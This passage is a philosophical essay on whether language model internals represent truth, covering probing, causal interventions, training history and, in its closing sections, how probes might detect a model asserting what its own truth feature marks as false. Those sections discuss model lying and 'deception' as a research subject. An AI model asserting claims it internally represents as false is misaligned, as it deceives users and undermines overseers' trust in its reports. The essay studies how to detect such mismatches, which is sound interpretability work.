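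The information criterion requires the activations to carry information about the property in question. This applies to the whole pattern of activations across the task, because a single reading of −2 is uninformative unless we know how readings vary. Let *H*(*Z*) be the uncertainty about property *Z* before anyone looks at the activations *h*, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information. A probe's expected loss *L*, which measures how badly its probabilities fit the right answers, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a good probe guarantees a minimum amount of information:

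$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\geq\; H(Z) - L$$

Half of the 1,000 statements in the invented test were true, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe that uses only whether the feature is active, and assigns "true" a probability of 87% when it is and 5.5% when it isn't, has an average loss of about 0.44 bits. If it did equally well on new statements, the activations would carry at least 0.56 bits of information about truth. The same calculation gives 0.64 bits for "true or widely repeated", so the information criterion, like correlation, doesn't favour the shorter description.

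The use criterion requires the system to use this information in its task. To test it, a researcher reduces the information and checks whether the output gets worse. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the property. Harding's solution is to train a set of probes that could plausibly read it in the same way, such as linear probes that are no larger than they need to be. An intervention *a* on the activations meets the ablation condition if it makes every successful probe *g* in this set less certain about the property:

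$$H\big(g(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g(h(s))\big)$$

For instance, if a probe gave "true" a probability of 90% before the intervention and 60% after it, its uncertainty would rise from 0.47 to 0.97 bits. The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged, which Harding calls the control condition. Otherwise the output might get worse because the intervention had damaged something else.

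The output also has to get worse in the way we would expect if the model used the information. A model that continues "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses information about whether the noun is singular or plural, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50% each. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might lower the model's score, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model had been using that information.

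For the misrepresentation criterion, the researcher makes a correction and looks for an improvement. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that every probe in the set moves toward the correct label, again leaving other properties alone. With *p* as the correct distribution of labels, the condition is:

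$$D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, g(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, g(h(s))\big)$$

The symbol on each side stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. "Waltzes" is certainly a noun here, so the divergence depends only on the probability that the probe gives to "noun". Raising that probability from 20% to 70% would reduce the divergence from 2.3 to 0.5 bits. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations had misrepresented the word. Harding (2023), the first version of the paper, required only that the output improve, but the later version again requires it to improve in an expected way.

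This test distinguishes a mistaken representation from a missing one. If the activations carry no information about nouns and verbs, BERT doesn't represent the distinction and can't misrepresent it. In misrepresentation, the pattern as a whole carries the information, but the later layers treat this input as having a label it lacks. The fault may be in the encoder, or the encoder may be working as usual on unusual inputs. Harding notes that theories like Neander's usually don't count the case of unusual inputs as misrepresentation, which fits the view that the frog is right about the pellet.

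Suppose the task is to answer factual questions correctly. For the truth feature, the researcher could take a popular misconception that the model endorses and that activates the feature, then move the activations toward "false". If the model then calls the claim a myth, the feature had misrepresented it. The model had made this mistake before the intervention, which only revealed it.

But the test begins with a property that the researcher has chosen. If that property is "true or widely repeated", the reading on a popular misconception is already correct, so there is no error to fix. The control condition could help if the researcher changed what the activations convey about truth while preserving what they convey about "true or widely repeated", and then checked whether the answer improved. This is possible only if the activations carry the two properties separately, because changing a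 single feature that carried both would change both. Harding accepts that when a researcher can't control for one property while changing another, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

A common shortcut is to copy activations from another input, as in the experiment that copies a truth feature's value from a true sentence into the processing of the ten-per-cent sentence. Harding objects that the researcher must already know that the model represented the other input correctly. The experiment shows what the model would have done with the copied activations, which isn't necessarily what it would have done had it represented the original input correctly.

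A negative result is also hard to interpret. Backup mechanisms in later layers can cancel the effect of a change, and a large change can push the activations outside their usual range and cause strange behaviour unrelated to the property. Harding presents the tests as ideals that real experiments meet to different degrees.

### Two faces that match

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard, takes a slightly different approach, starting with a hypothesis about the whole algorithm a network runs and giving each internal state the content of the step it carries out. The example is a puzzle with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches.

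A small circuit can solve the puzzle in three steps. One variable is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, and another does the same for the faces. The output is 1 if these two variables are equal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shapes match and both faces are smiling. Both variables are then 1, and so is the output, which is correct. If a researcher sets the face variable to 0 and changes nothing else, the output becomes 0, which is wrong. The face variable now has the value it normally has when the faces differ, and the last step computes the output as if they did.

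The variable means "the two faces match" because of its place in the circuit, given what the inputs and outputs mean. The theory doesn't explain where the inputs and outputs get their meanings. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee correct internal states. If the shape variable were wrong as well, both variables would be 0, and the output would again be 1, the correct answer.

Because a neural network's components aren't labelled with variables such as "faces match", researchers look for a mapping from its activations to the variables of the circuit. The network implements the circuit if changing the activations always has the same effect as the corresponding change in the circuit. Geiger and other colleagues found such a mapping in a network trained on this kind of puzzle. After rotating the space of activations, they found directions that played the role of each variable, although no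 group of neurons did. Those directions then get their content from the variables.

### The rival that includes the mistake

In the example so far, the researcher caused the error. Now suppose a network gets every pair of faces right except one, treating a smile on the left and a frown on the right as a match. Calling this misrepresentation assumes that the network runs the original circuit, which Geiger, Harding and Icard themselves question. A rival circuit could have a variable that means "the faces match, or there is a smile on the left and a frown on the right". This circuit agrees with the network on every input, so strictly speaking the network implements the rival rather than the original. In the rival, the variable is correct to take the value 1 for that pair.

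This is the disjunction problem again, except that the extra "or" is now in a description of the network's algorithm. If we choose the description that fits the network most closely, we will always choose the rival, because an algorithm that never makes the mistake can't match a network that does. Looking at how the network uses its states doesn't solve the problem, since the rival describes that use as accurately as it describes the causes. To say that the network has misrepresented anything, we need a reason to prefer a description that fits it less well.

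One possible reason is simplicity. Ten facial expressions make 100 ordered pairs, and the rule "the faces match" fits the network's behaviour on 99 of them. Adding an exception would make the rule longer to cover one pair, so it's reasonable to treat the network's output for that pair as an error. But with only two expressions, smiling and frowning, "the faces match" fits three of the four pairs, while "the left face is at least as cheerful as the right" fits all four and is about as simple. The network may well be computing the second rule. Simplicity therefore works best for identifying isolated mistakes. When mistakes follow a pattern, a simple description of the pattern is often available, as "widely repeated" is for many popular misconceptions.

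Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest that a system may treat its wrong answers as errors and tend to correct them. The network would then be moving toward the original circuit as an ideal. Similarly, if a frog spat out pellets and gradually stopped snapping at them, that would show that it treats pellets as failures and learns from them. The rival description fits the frog's current behavior, but it doesn't explain why the frog is snapping at pellets less often.

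Correction is a better reason than simplicity because it can apply to mistakes that follow a pattern. If the network learns from feedback to reject the smile and the frown, we have grounds for calling its earlier treatment of them an error, however simple the rule behind it was. But a network whose weights no longer change has no tendency of its own to correct itself. A user might point out its mistakes, or a developer might retrain it, but then the standard comes from the larger system that includes those people. Correction also moves a network only toward what its feedback rewards, which need not be the truth.

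The paper puts most weight on generalisation. Researchers rarely want to explain only the answers a system has already given, and a good account of its algorithm should predict what it will do with new inputs. If a child solves the puzzle by checking whether each pair matches, the child should also be able to solve it when up and down arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the internal state meant at most that faces match, not that things match in general. Huang and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that locating such variables helps to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

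Prediction can rule out a rival description that researchers have fitted too closely to their examples. If the network treats a smile and a frown as a match only because of some accident of training, that exception won't help predict what it does with arrows. But suppose a researcher tests the truth feature on 100 popular misconceptions that weren't in the original 1,000 statements, and it is active on 60 of them. "True or widely repeated" predicts all 60 activations, while "true" predicts none. Prediction favours the description that captures the system's lasting habits, including bad ones. The frog will also snap at a new kind of pellet, but this doesn't show that its prey-catching system is for catching pellets.

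### When any network runs any algorithm

The mapping from activations to variables creates another problem. A circuit could solve the same puzzle without a variable for the faces. One part checks whether the shapes match, a second computes the answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies the second part. A researcher can still define "the faces match" as the condition that the two parts have equal values. This definition works on every input, because the faces match exactly when either the shapes match and the answer is "yes", or the shapes don't match and the answer is "no".

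The researcher can even intervene on the redefined variable. Rewriting the second part so that it always takes the opposite value to the first makes the circuit behave as though the faces were different, just as setting the face variable to 0 does in the original circuit. Yet many people would say that this circuit never checks whether the faces match, and that the researcher has introduced the variable from outside.

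According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if researchers may use any mapping at all, every neural network that meets some mild conditions implements every algorithm for its task. Roughly, the network must give the right outputs, be large enough to hold the algorithm, and lose almost no information between layers. A claim that some network represents "the faces match" would then be almost uninformative, because a researcher could find a variable with that content in any network that solves the puzzle. Shea makes a similar complaint about theories on which a state represents whatever has a matching structure, since such matches are too easy to find.

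The mappings exist in principle but can be very hard to find, and Sutter and colleagues failed to learn them even with flexible, multi-layered networks designed for the purpose. Researchers could avoid most of the problem by allowing only linear mappings, such as the rotation in the puzzle network. This is reasonable if later layers mostly read information linearly, but we can't assume they always do. For example, small networks that repeat sequences of symbols store the sequences in a way that no linear mapping can recover.

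Geiger, Harding and Icard keep the permissive definition of implementation but give up the idea that every implemented algorithm explains much. They think an algorithm explains a network's behaviour if its variables correspond to states that are native to the way the network works, so that new inputs produce the right states without a researcher's help. This stops the most contrived mappings from counting as explanations, but it doesn't settle whether a feature represents "true" or "true or widely repeated", because both could correspond to the same direction, and a linear probe can read either.

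### Before an activation counts as false

A use-based theory can call an activation of the truth feature false only if something in the model uses the feature. A probe can find a direction that separates true from false statements even if later layers ignore it. In that case, the probe's reading may still be useful to a researcher, who can be wrong in relying on it, but a wrong reading is not a mistake by the model. Only interventions on the model can establish whether something in it uses a given truth feature.

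The use also has to belong to a task. For example, a model might be continuing a page from an old self-help book, just after the claim that humans use only ten per cent of their brains. The truth feature is active, and the model goes on to write about unlocking the other ninety. If a researcher changed the reading to "false", the model might add a correction that the book would never have contained. That would make its answer better as factual advice but worse as a prediction of the text. By Harding's test, the original activation therefore misrepresents the claim relative to the task of giving factual advice, but not relative to the task of predicting the text. Harding leaves the choice of task to the researcher. This is enough for comparing experiments, but it makes whether the model has made an error depend partly on the researcher's choice.

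Millikan, Neander and Shea look for a standard of success in the system's past, so that the researcher doesn't have to make that decision. The standard can't depend on what the feature does now, or it would change whenever the feature's behaviour did. For frogs, it comes from generations of snapping that did or didn't catch food. A language model's past is its training, so the truth feature can be wrong about the brain myth only if training gave the parts of the model that use the feature a task they would fail by treating the myth as true.

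## What training selects a truth feature to do

Developers train most chatbots in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model reads part of a passage from a huge collection of text and predicts the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it assigns to the actual next token. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further to give answers that people prefer or that pass some other test.

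Philosophers disagree about what job this training could give a feature. The job might be to track which words tend to follow which, what people say or believe, or what is true. Suppose the model states the brain myth and its truth feature reads "true". The reading may or may not be a mistake, depending on the job:

| The feature's job is to track | Reading "true" on the brain myth |
|---|---|
| Which words follow which | Correct in passages that go on to treat the myth as fact, mistaken in passages that go on to debunk it |
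| What people commonly say | Correct, because people often repeat the myth |
| What is true | Mistaken |

### Which words follow which

Pretraining penalises a model according to the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{penalty} = -\log_2 p$$

Suppose 100 passages in the training text state the brain myth and ask whether it is true, and 70 continue with "Yes" and 30 with "No". A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.88 bits. A model that gives it only 5%, because the claim is false, averages 3.05 bits. Training therefore pushes the model toward 70%. The penalties would be the same if the myth were true, because they depend only on the model's probabilities and the answers in the text.

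*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that, given this kind of training, any implicit beliefs language models have would be about statistical correlations between tokens. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which, so its internal workings can't be sensitive to whether the words are true. On his view, such a model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda only in the sense that Wikipedia does.

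*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, uses teleosemantics, the family of theories that includes Millikan's and Neander's, to reach a similar conclusion about pretrained models. It argues that language models have serious trouble meeting these theories' requirement for the right history of selection, and that the features of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning facts about which words appear together.

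Selection might lead to this result because pretraining can reward false predictions as well as true ones. Snapping at a pellet never fed a frog, so Millikan can leave pellets out of the content of the frog's signal. But whenever the training text repeated a popular falsehood such as the brain myth, predicting it lowered the model's penalty just as predicting a truth would have.

### Truth as a means of prediction

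Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, think that arguments like Shanahan's rest on a mistake. They accept that a model's output is a prediction about tokens, but deny that we can infer from this how the model makes the prediction. Tracking what is true might be a good way to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans track the truth about some things, some of the time. They conclude only that truth-tracking is a hypothesis worth taking seriously. To confirm it, researchers would have to find a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and show that the model uses these marks to produce its output.

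*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives a reason to expect such mechanisms. There are far more ways to describe facts than there are facts, so a model can save a lot of capacity by representing the facts behind the text instead of memorising sentences. The paper's best example is Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. It was never given the rules or shown a board, but it developed directions in its activations that encode which player holds each square. When researchers edited those activations to change a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

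On this account, predicting the next token is the network's proximate function, and tracking the board is an ultimate function that it serves by predicting tokens. But Coelho Mollo and Millière are cautious about extending this to ordinary text, and expect pretraining alone to produce this kind of content only in limited domains. Othello's fixed rules determine which moves can come next, whereas people can write almost anything about the brain.

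Levinstein and Herrmann are right that the training goal doesn't rule out truth-tracking. It's harder to show that a particular feature has the function of tracking truth, especially when the evidence concerns popular misconceptions. What people write about capital cities nearly always matches the truth, but this isn't so for the brain myth, and where the two differ, pretraining rewards the model for predicting what people write.

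A truth feature could still help if the model also tracked who was writing. Suppose the 70 passages with the answer "Yes" come from self-help books and the 30 with "No" come from neurology textbooks. Without using the source, a model can't get its average penalty below 0.88 bits. It could get close to zero by marking the myth as false and predicting that textbook authors know this and self-help authors don't. But a feature for what appears in textbooks would do equally well, since the textbooks are correct here.

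Tracking truth has a clearer advantage over tracking opinion when facts shape the text without anyone forming an opinion first. For instance, a page of computer output may contain the product of 487 and 36, which is 17,532, even if nobody has written about that calculation. A model that can multiply will predict this number better than one that only tracks what people say. Claims about how much of the brain people use are rarely like this, because nearly all the text about them comes from people who already have a view.

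### Williams and the capital of Poland

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) offers a way to test whether a model uses facts about the world or only facts about text. Williams starts from representations that work like maps. A set of internal states has a structural correspondence with a set of things if relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found a modest correspondence of this kind in models trained only on text, which tend to have similar activations for the names of similar colours.

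Such a correspondence isn't enough for representation. The way people use colour words also mirrors the colours, so the model might be relying only on patterns in the words, with the match to the colours as a by-product. Williams therefore also requires that the model's later processing depend on the relations among its internal states, and that the match between those relations and the world help explain why the model succeeds at its task. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

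Some evidence suggests that models meet the first requirement. Merullo and colleagues found that a model asked for the capital of Poland added a particular vector to its activations, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, the vector often moved the answer toward the right capital, but had no effect in 37% of cases.

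Williams sees a greater obstacle to the second requirement. A text-only model takes in and produces only text, so it isn't obvious how a match with anything outside text could explain its success. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry with an imagined octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but it has never come across a coconut and, they argue, can't connect the word with one.

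Williams replies that success at a text task can depend on the world. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still write "Warsaw". A model that also answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. To decide which task a model has, Williams looks at what its training stabilised. A model with only pretraining has the task of predicting text, so "Warsaw" is a success.

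Even then, the model could represent the real capital while computing its prediction. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start with the correct capital and then change its answer to a wrong one. So knowing the whole system's task isn't enough to determine what each internal state represents.

Williams proposes a test that uses cases where the true answer differs from the most common word pairing. "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". A researcher could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the common word pairs more closely, then compare the effects on performance, which for a pretrained model means how well it predicts text. If matching the real capitals more closely helps more, the model uses the match with the capitals.

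Chen and colleagues ran part of such an experiment in 2023. They pushed two models' activations away from the values that fitted a city's real coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that both models had only been pretrained, so the researchers should have measured how well they predicted text instead of whether their answers were true. The researchers also didn't compare real geography with patterns in the use of place names, so the experiment can't show which the models relied on.

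Researchers could adapt the design to a truth feature if they can change truth separately from popularity, as in Harding's tests. Suppose they correct the feature's reading on the brain myth, and the model gets better at predicting that a self-help author will repeat the myth. This would be good evidence that the model uses the feature for truth and that the original reading was a mistake. If the correction instead made the model wrongly predict that the author would debunk the myth, the feature would look more like a record of what people say.

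### What raters reward

Fine-tuning adds a standard that pretraining lacks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Developers often ask the raters to prefer answers that are honest and accurate as well as helpful.

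Williams argues that fine-tuning changes the model's task because it can select against an answer for being false, whereas pretraining doesn't penalise a likely continuation for being false. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of judges who rank answers only by how truthful they are. Training then favours internal states that carry information about the world, because those states help the model give truthful answers. The model can still make factual errors, but the states have this purpose because training selected them for it. If these arguments are right, a truth feature that reads "true" on the brain myth has failed to do what training selected it to do.

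*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* agrees that fine-tuning changes what features represent, but argues that they come to represent human beliefs. People express those beliefs in the training text and in their judgements of the model's outputs. On that view, the feature is right about the myth if it matches what the relevant people believe.

The disagreement is about what causes the reward. Suppose raters judge answers to 100 questions from memory. They know the right answer to 90 and share a popular misconception about the other 10. Their ratings match their beliefs on all 100 questions, so on those 10 training rewards the false answer and penalises the true one. A frog can miss its food most of the time, but pellets still don't feed it, whereas an answer that repeats the raters' misconception earns the full reward. So when raters rely on their own beliefs, the case that the feature's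 job is to track human belief seems stronger.

Levinstein and Herrmann describe the same difficulty in training probes. A probe learns to predict the labels people give to statements, which match the truth only if nobody has made a mistake. One widely used dataset labels as true the statement that humans have five senses, though scientists often count more. If enough labels are wrong in this way, a probe could score better by tracking what people commonly believe than by tracking truth.

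Some critics object to relying on humans at all. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that text-only models have access to truths only through the people who supply their data and feedback, and that those people can easily distort them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, adds that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to find food and flee danger, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language. On this view, a model's history of selection is connected to the world through the raters.

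Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most people also depend on others for what they know about enriched uranium, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, likewise sees nothing unusual in a causal link that runs through other people's words, and thinks the difficulty is whether a model's functions could concern the world. The uranium example shows that a feature could be about brains even if the model has never encountered one. But "people believe that humans use only ten per cent of their brains" is also about brains, so the example doesn't show whether the feature's job is to track what people believe or what is true.

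A better argument that training selects the feature to track truth might appeal to slower forms of selection. Developers who discover that their raters rewarded the brain myth will probably correct the ratings, and customers may abandon a model that keeps misleading them. These pressures favour truth even when a particular batch of ratings doesn't. But if nobody notices the mistake, the argument depends on what developers intended or would have done, much as Dretske's learning period depended on the teacher's intention to teach "dog" instead of "dog or fox".

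The feature may also track something people have no word for. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models trained under such unfamiliar pressures may have partly or wholly "alien" contents. For instance, a feature might track whether a claim would satisfy a rater who has two minutes to check it. This feature would usually agree with both truth and common belief, but it would make different mistakes from a feature that tracked either one.

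### When something checks the answer

Developers also train models on problems where a program can check the answer, such as arithmetic or code that must pass tests. A wrong sum earns no reward, however many people believe it. If measurements replaced the raters on the 10 misconceptions in the example, the reward would match the truth on all 100 questions and common belief on only 90. This would give the truth feature a history much more like the frog's, because a popular falsehood would no longer earn a reward.

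How much this helps depends on the check. An answer key usually records what its compilers believed, so using one may only replace raters' beliefs with experts' beliefs. Running a program tests what it does, but a faulty program can pass incomplete tests. A feature that helps a model pass may therefore have the function of tracking what the tests accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots as a case with a more direct connection to the world. Some recent models learn from images, language and records of physical actions together, and training favours some of their internal states because those states help the robot act successfully.

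It's less clear whether a function that a feature acquires through training on checked problems extends to other subjects. Nobody can check the brain myth by running code, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their conclusion about fine-tuning to domains where it emphasised accuracy. If the same feature is active on both correct sums and the myth, and later layers use it the same way in both cases, it would be reasonable to say that the feature has one function, which it acquired through training on sums and performs badly on claims about the brain. But if the model has separate truth directions for different subjects, training on checked arithmetic may not change the function of the direction for claims about the brain.

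A truth feature can also predate the training that gives it a function. Pretraining may have produced the feature, and fine-tuning may have changed only how later layers use it. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the feature can still gain a function if further training preserves it because of the information it carries. Researchers would need evidence that fine-tuning preserved the feature for that reason, since it might have survived only because nothing in fine-tuning selected against it.

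### The same network with a different past

Suppose a company fine-tunes two copies of a model on the same questions. Raters score one copy's answers from memory, and laboratory measurements determine the other's scores. The questions don't include the brain myth or any other misconception, so both copies get the same scores and end up with identical weights. Both then state the myth while their truth features read "true".

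If a feature's content depends on what caused the rewards in training, the reading could be correct in the first copy, where human belief caused them, and mistaken in the second, where measurement did. No experiment on the networks could reveal this difference. Many people will find that hard to accept, since the two features have the same causes and effects on every possible input.

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson described a more extreme case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical duplicate of a man. This Swampman walks and talks like the original, but he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so theories that base content on history seem to imply that his thoughts are about nothing. Shea gives the same answer as for the machine that an earthquake assembled. Landau and Keren (2026) report in *The Concept of Representation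 in ML* that Swampman's states can gain content once he begins to learn from feedback.

A chatbot with fixed weights can't change in this way, although it may adapt within a conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that examples in a prompt can give a model a temporary task about the world, and that its processing may then favour activations that help with that task. Even if they are right, the resulting standard would last only as long as the conversation and would depend on the user's choice of examples.

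Yetman avoids the problem by defining representation without reference to history. On this definition, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing that the system can exploit, if exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and if the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The two copies of the model meet these conditions equally, so their truth features represent the same things. Yetman also objects to tying representation to success. A map of Toronto is still a map of Toronto even if someone consistently holds it the wrong way round and so consistently gets lost.

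The map example shows that a representation can lead to failure when the system uses it badly, but it doesn't explain what makes a reading false. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent only text or also the wider world. A feature's present causes alone don't settle whether it represents "true" or "true or widely repeated". A standard based on past rewards can sometimes settle this, but it requires treating identical networks differently if their past rewards differed.

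Researchers who only want to predict what a model will write next can ignore how it was trained, because the two copies will write the same things. To call the feature's reading on the brain myth an error, they would need to know how the developers scored the answers during training and whether that scoring shaped the feature.

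## How each account classifies the disagreement

Suppose the model asserts the brain myth while its truth feature reads "false". Indicator semantics and use-based theories differ on what the reading means, so they can also differ on whether the model has lied. Dretske and Millikan developed their theories with gauges, frogs and human beliefs in mind, and applying them to a lie detector takes extra steps that a defender of either theory could dispute.

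### No room for honest error

Suppose a feature meets Dretske's strict standard in both directions, so that it reads "true" only on true statements and "false" only on false ones:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{reads "true"}) = 1 \qquad P(\text{false} \mid \text{reads "false"}) = 1$$

Whenever the model asserts a false statement, the feature can't read "true", so it either reads "false" or gives no reading. If it reads "false", the model has asserted something that its own internal signal contradicts. This holds whether the model repeats the myth out of ignorance or to mislead.

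If such a contradiction is enough for a lie, the model's lies are exactly the false statements the feature covers. When the model makes 200 statements and 30 are false, a lie detector built on the feature flags those 30, as a perfect fact-checker would. That would be very useful, but it would not measure honesty, because a feature that never reads "true" on a false statement rules out honest error.

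Real features are less accurate. In the invented test of 1,000 statements, the feature marks 68 falsehoods as "true", and these look like honest errors if the model asserts them. But on the strict view, "true" here means "true, widely repeated or exactly dated", so all 68 readings are correct. Similarly, "false" means "false or surprising", which also fits a true but surprising statement. So when the model asserts a falsehood that the feature marks as "false", the reading doesn't contradict the assertion, and the model isn't lying. On this view, an asserted falsehood is therefore neither an error nor a lie when the feature is imperfect, though it would always be a lie if the feature were perfect.

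### The indicator theorist's reply

A defender of the indicator view can object to this argument that carrying information is different from believing it. In Dretske's example, you glance at a room where 28 people are in plain view. Your visual experience carries the information that there are 28 people, but you don't believe it, because you haven't counted. If you then tell a friend that there were about 25, you are mistaken but not lying. A model could likewise carry the information that the brain myth is false without believing it.

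Dretske thinks that recognising something requires discarding information. A program that recognises the letter A must ignore its size, colour and orientation, and enter the same state for every A. With a truth probe, the researcher's classifier may be what discards the irrelevant information, and the procedure doesn't show that the model's later layers do the same. The probe's accuracy might only show that the model has information about truth in the way that you have information about the number of people in a room before you count them.

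Beliefs also help to steer behaviour. On Dretske's 1988 account, a state that has gained its function by controlling behaviour is, as the philosopher Stephen Stich puts it, "a belief, or at least a proto-belief". Honest error is possible again on this account, but accepting it means giving up the pure indicator view. Researchers can no longer tell from correlation alone whether the model has a belief to contradict, so they have to find out how the feature affects behaviour.

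Ludwig (1993) objects in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that a belief doesn't produce any particular behaviour by itself. Someone who believes that you insulted them might hit you, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on their other beliefs and desires. The same problem arises for lying. Suppose training gave a "false" reading control over answers such as "That's a myth". When the model lies, it has the same reading but asserts the myth. The role the reading acquired in training explains the honest correction but not the lie.

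Dretske's defenders could say that training gives the reading a broader role, in which its effect depends on the model's other states. Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement could single out such a role. Training on many kinds of tasks may be more likely to do so, since it favours states that the model can use to produce many different answers.

Ludwig also argues that by the time a state has its function, it already causes the output, so its content can't explain why it causes that output. This objection matters less for lie detection, which requires knowing what the state represents and whether it contributes to the answer, but not how it came to do so.

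### A signal that is usually right

Weakened indication requires only that a reading be right often enough. In the invented test, 95% of the "false" readings are on false statements, so the reading can mean "false" if the threshold is 90%. Mistaken readings are possible again, and the model's assertion of the myth does conflict with the signal. But the correlation can't show whether the model relied on the signal when it wrote the myth. Two networks could have identical readings on every statement even if only one uses them to choose its answers, and weakened indication would have to classify both networks the same way.

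Studies of hidden knowledge often measure this kind of mismatch. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to some way of scoring answers, by pairing each correct answer with each wrong one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Two correct phrasings and five wrong answers make ten pairs, so if the correct answer scores higher in eight of them, *K* is 0.8. Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions to compare scores based on three models' output probabilities with scores from a classifier applied to their activations. The classifier ranked answers better for every model, with an average relative improvement of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

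On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. But the researchers had to supply the answer before the classifier could score it. The activations the classifier read may not have existed while the model was generating its own answers, so the model wasn't necessarily ignoring information it had.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examines whether a model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia internally represents the claim as false. Its probes outperform output-based measures on questions about common misconceptions but only match them on standard questions. An internal signal may therefore add the most information for claims like the brain myth. Here too, however, researchers supplied the answers instead of having the model generate them.

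### Liu and colleagues' classification

In 2023, Liu and colleagues sorted mismatches by how confident the model's answer and the probe were. They studied two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions from web searches, SciQ contains science exam questions, and CREAK contains true and false assertions written by crowdworkers. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers everywhere, but often only slightly:

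| Dataset | GPT2-XL's answers | Probe on GPT2-XL | GPT-J's answers | Probe on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

Liu and colleagues then looked at the probability that the model and the probe each gave to the correct answer, and divided both scales into thirds. When the model was confidently wrong, they called the mismatch confabulation if the probe was unsure and "deception" if the probe was confidently right. They put "deception" in quotation marks because they took the word from earlier papers. For example, when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 20%, the mismatch is confabulation if the probe gives it 50% and "deception" if the probe gives it 80%. Their third category, heterogeneity, covers mismatches that arise because the model and the probe do well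 on different questions.

CREAK was the only dataset where confident contradictions were common. They were rare on SciQ, even though the probe on GPT-J beat the model by 4.5 points. A weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities reached 90.5% on SciQ, more than either alone, so each had some information the other lacked. Liu and colleagues concluded that most mismatches came from different routes to an answer rather than an intention to give a wrong one.

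They also note that a confident contradiction between a model's answer and a probe's reading isn't enough to show that the model believes one thing and chooses to say another. Both can be confident even if the internal signal had no influence on the answer. The contradiction could be a lie, a mistake, or something unrelated to truth.

### Five cases

A use-based account separates these possibilities by what the reading does. Each needs a different intervention to identify it:

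| What happens | Strict indication | Use-based account | What an intervention would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asserts the myth, the feature reads "false", and this reading guides the choice of the myth | The model contradicts what it registers | Candidate lie | If a researcher sets the reading to "true", the model drops the myth |
| The model asserts the myth and the feature reads "false", but the model produces the myth without relying on the reading | The model contradicts what it registers | Error | If a researcher sets the reading to "true", the model still asserts the myth |
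| The model asserts the myth and the feature reads "false", but the feature's job is to track something else, such as how likely the wording is | The model contradicts what it registers | No conflict over truth | Changing the reading affects the model's wording but not its verdicts on what is true |
| The model asserts the myth and the feature reads "true" | No error, because the feature means something like "true or widely repeated" | Honest error | If a researcher sets the reading to "false", the model stops asserting the myth |
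| The model asserts a truth, the feature reads "false", and this reading guides the choice of the statement | No error, because the reading means something like "false or surprising" | Candidate lie that happens to be true | If a researcher sets the reading to "true", the model drops the statement |

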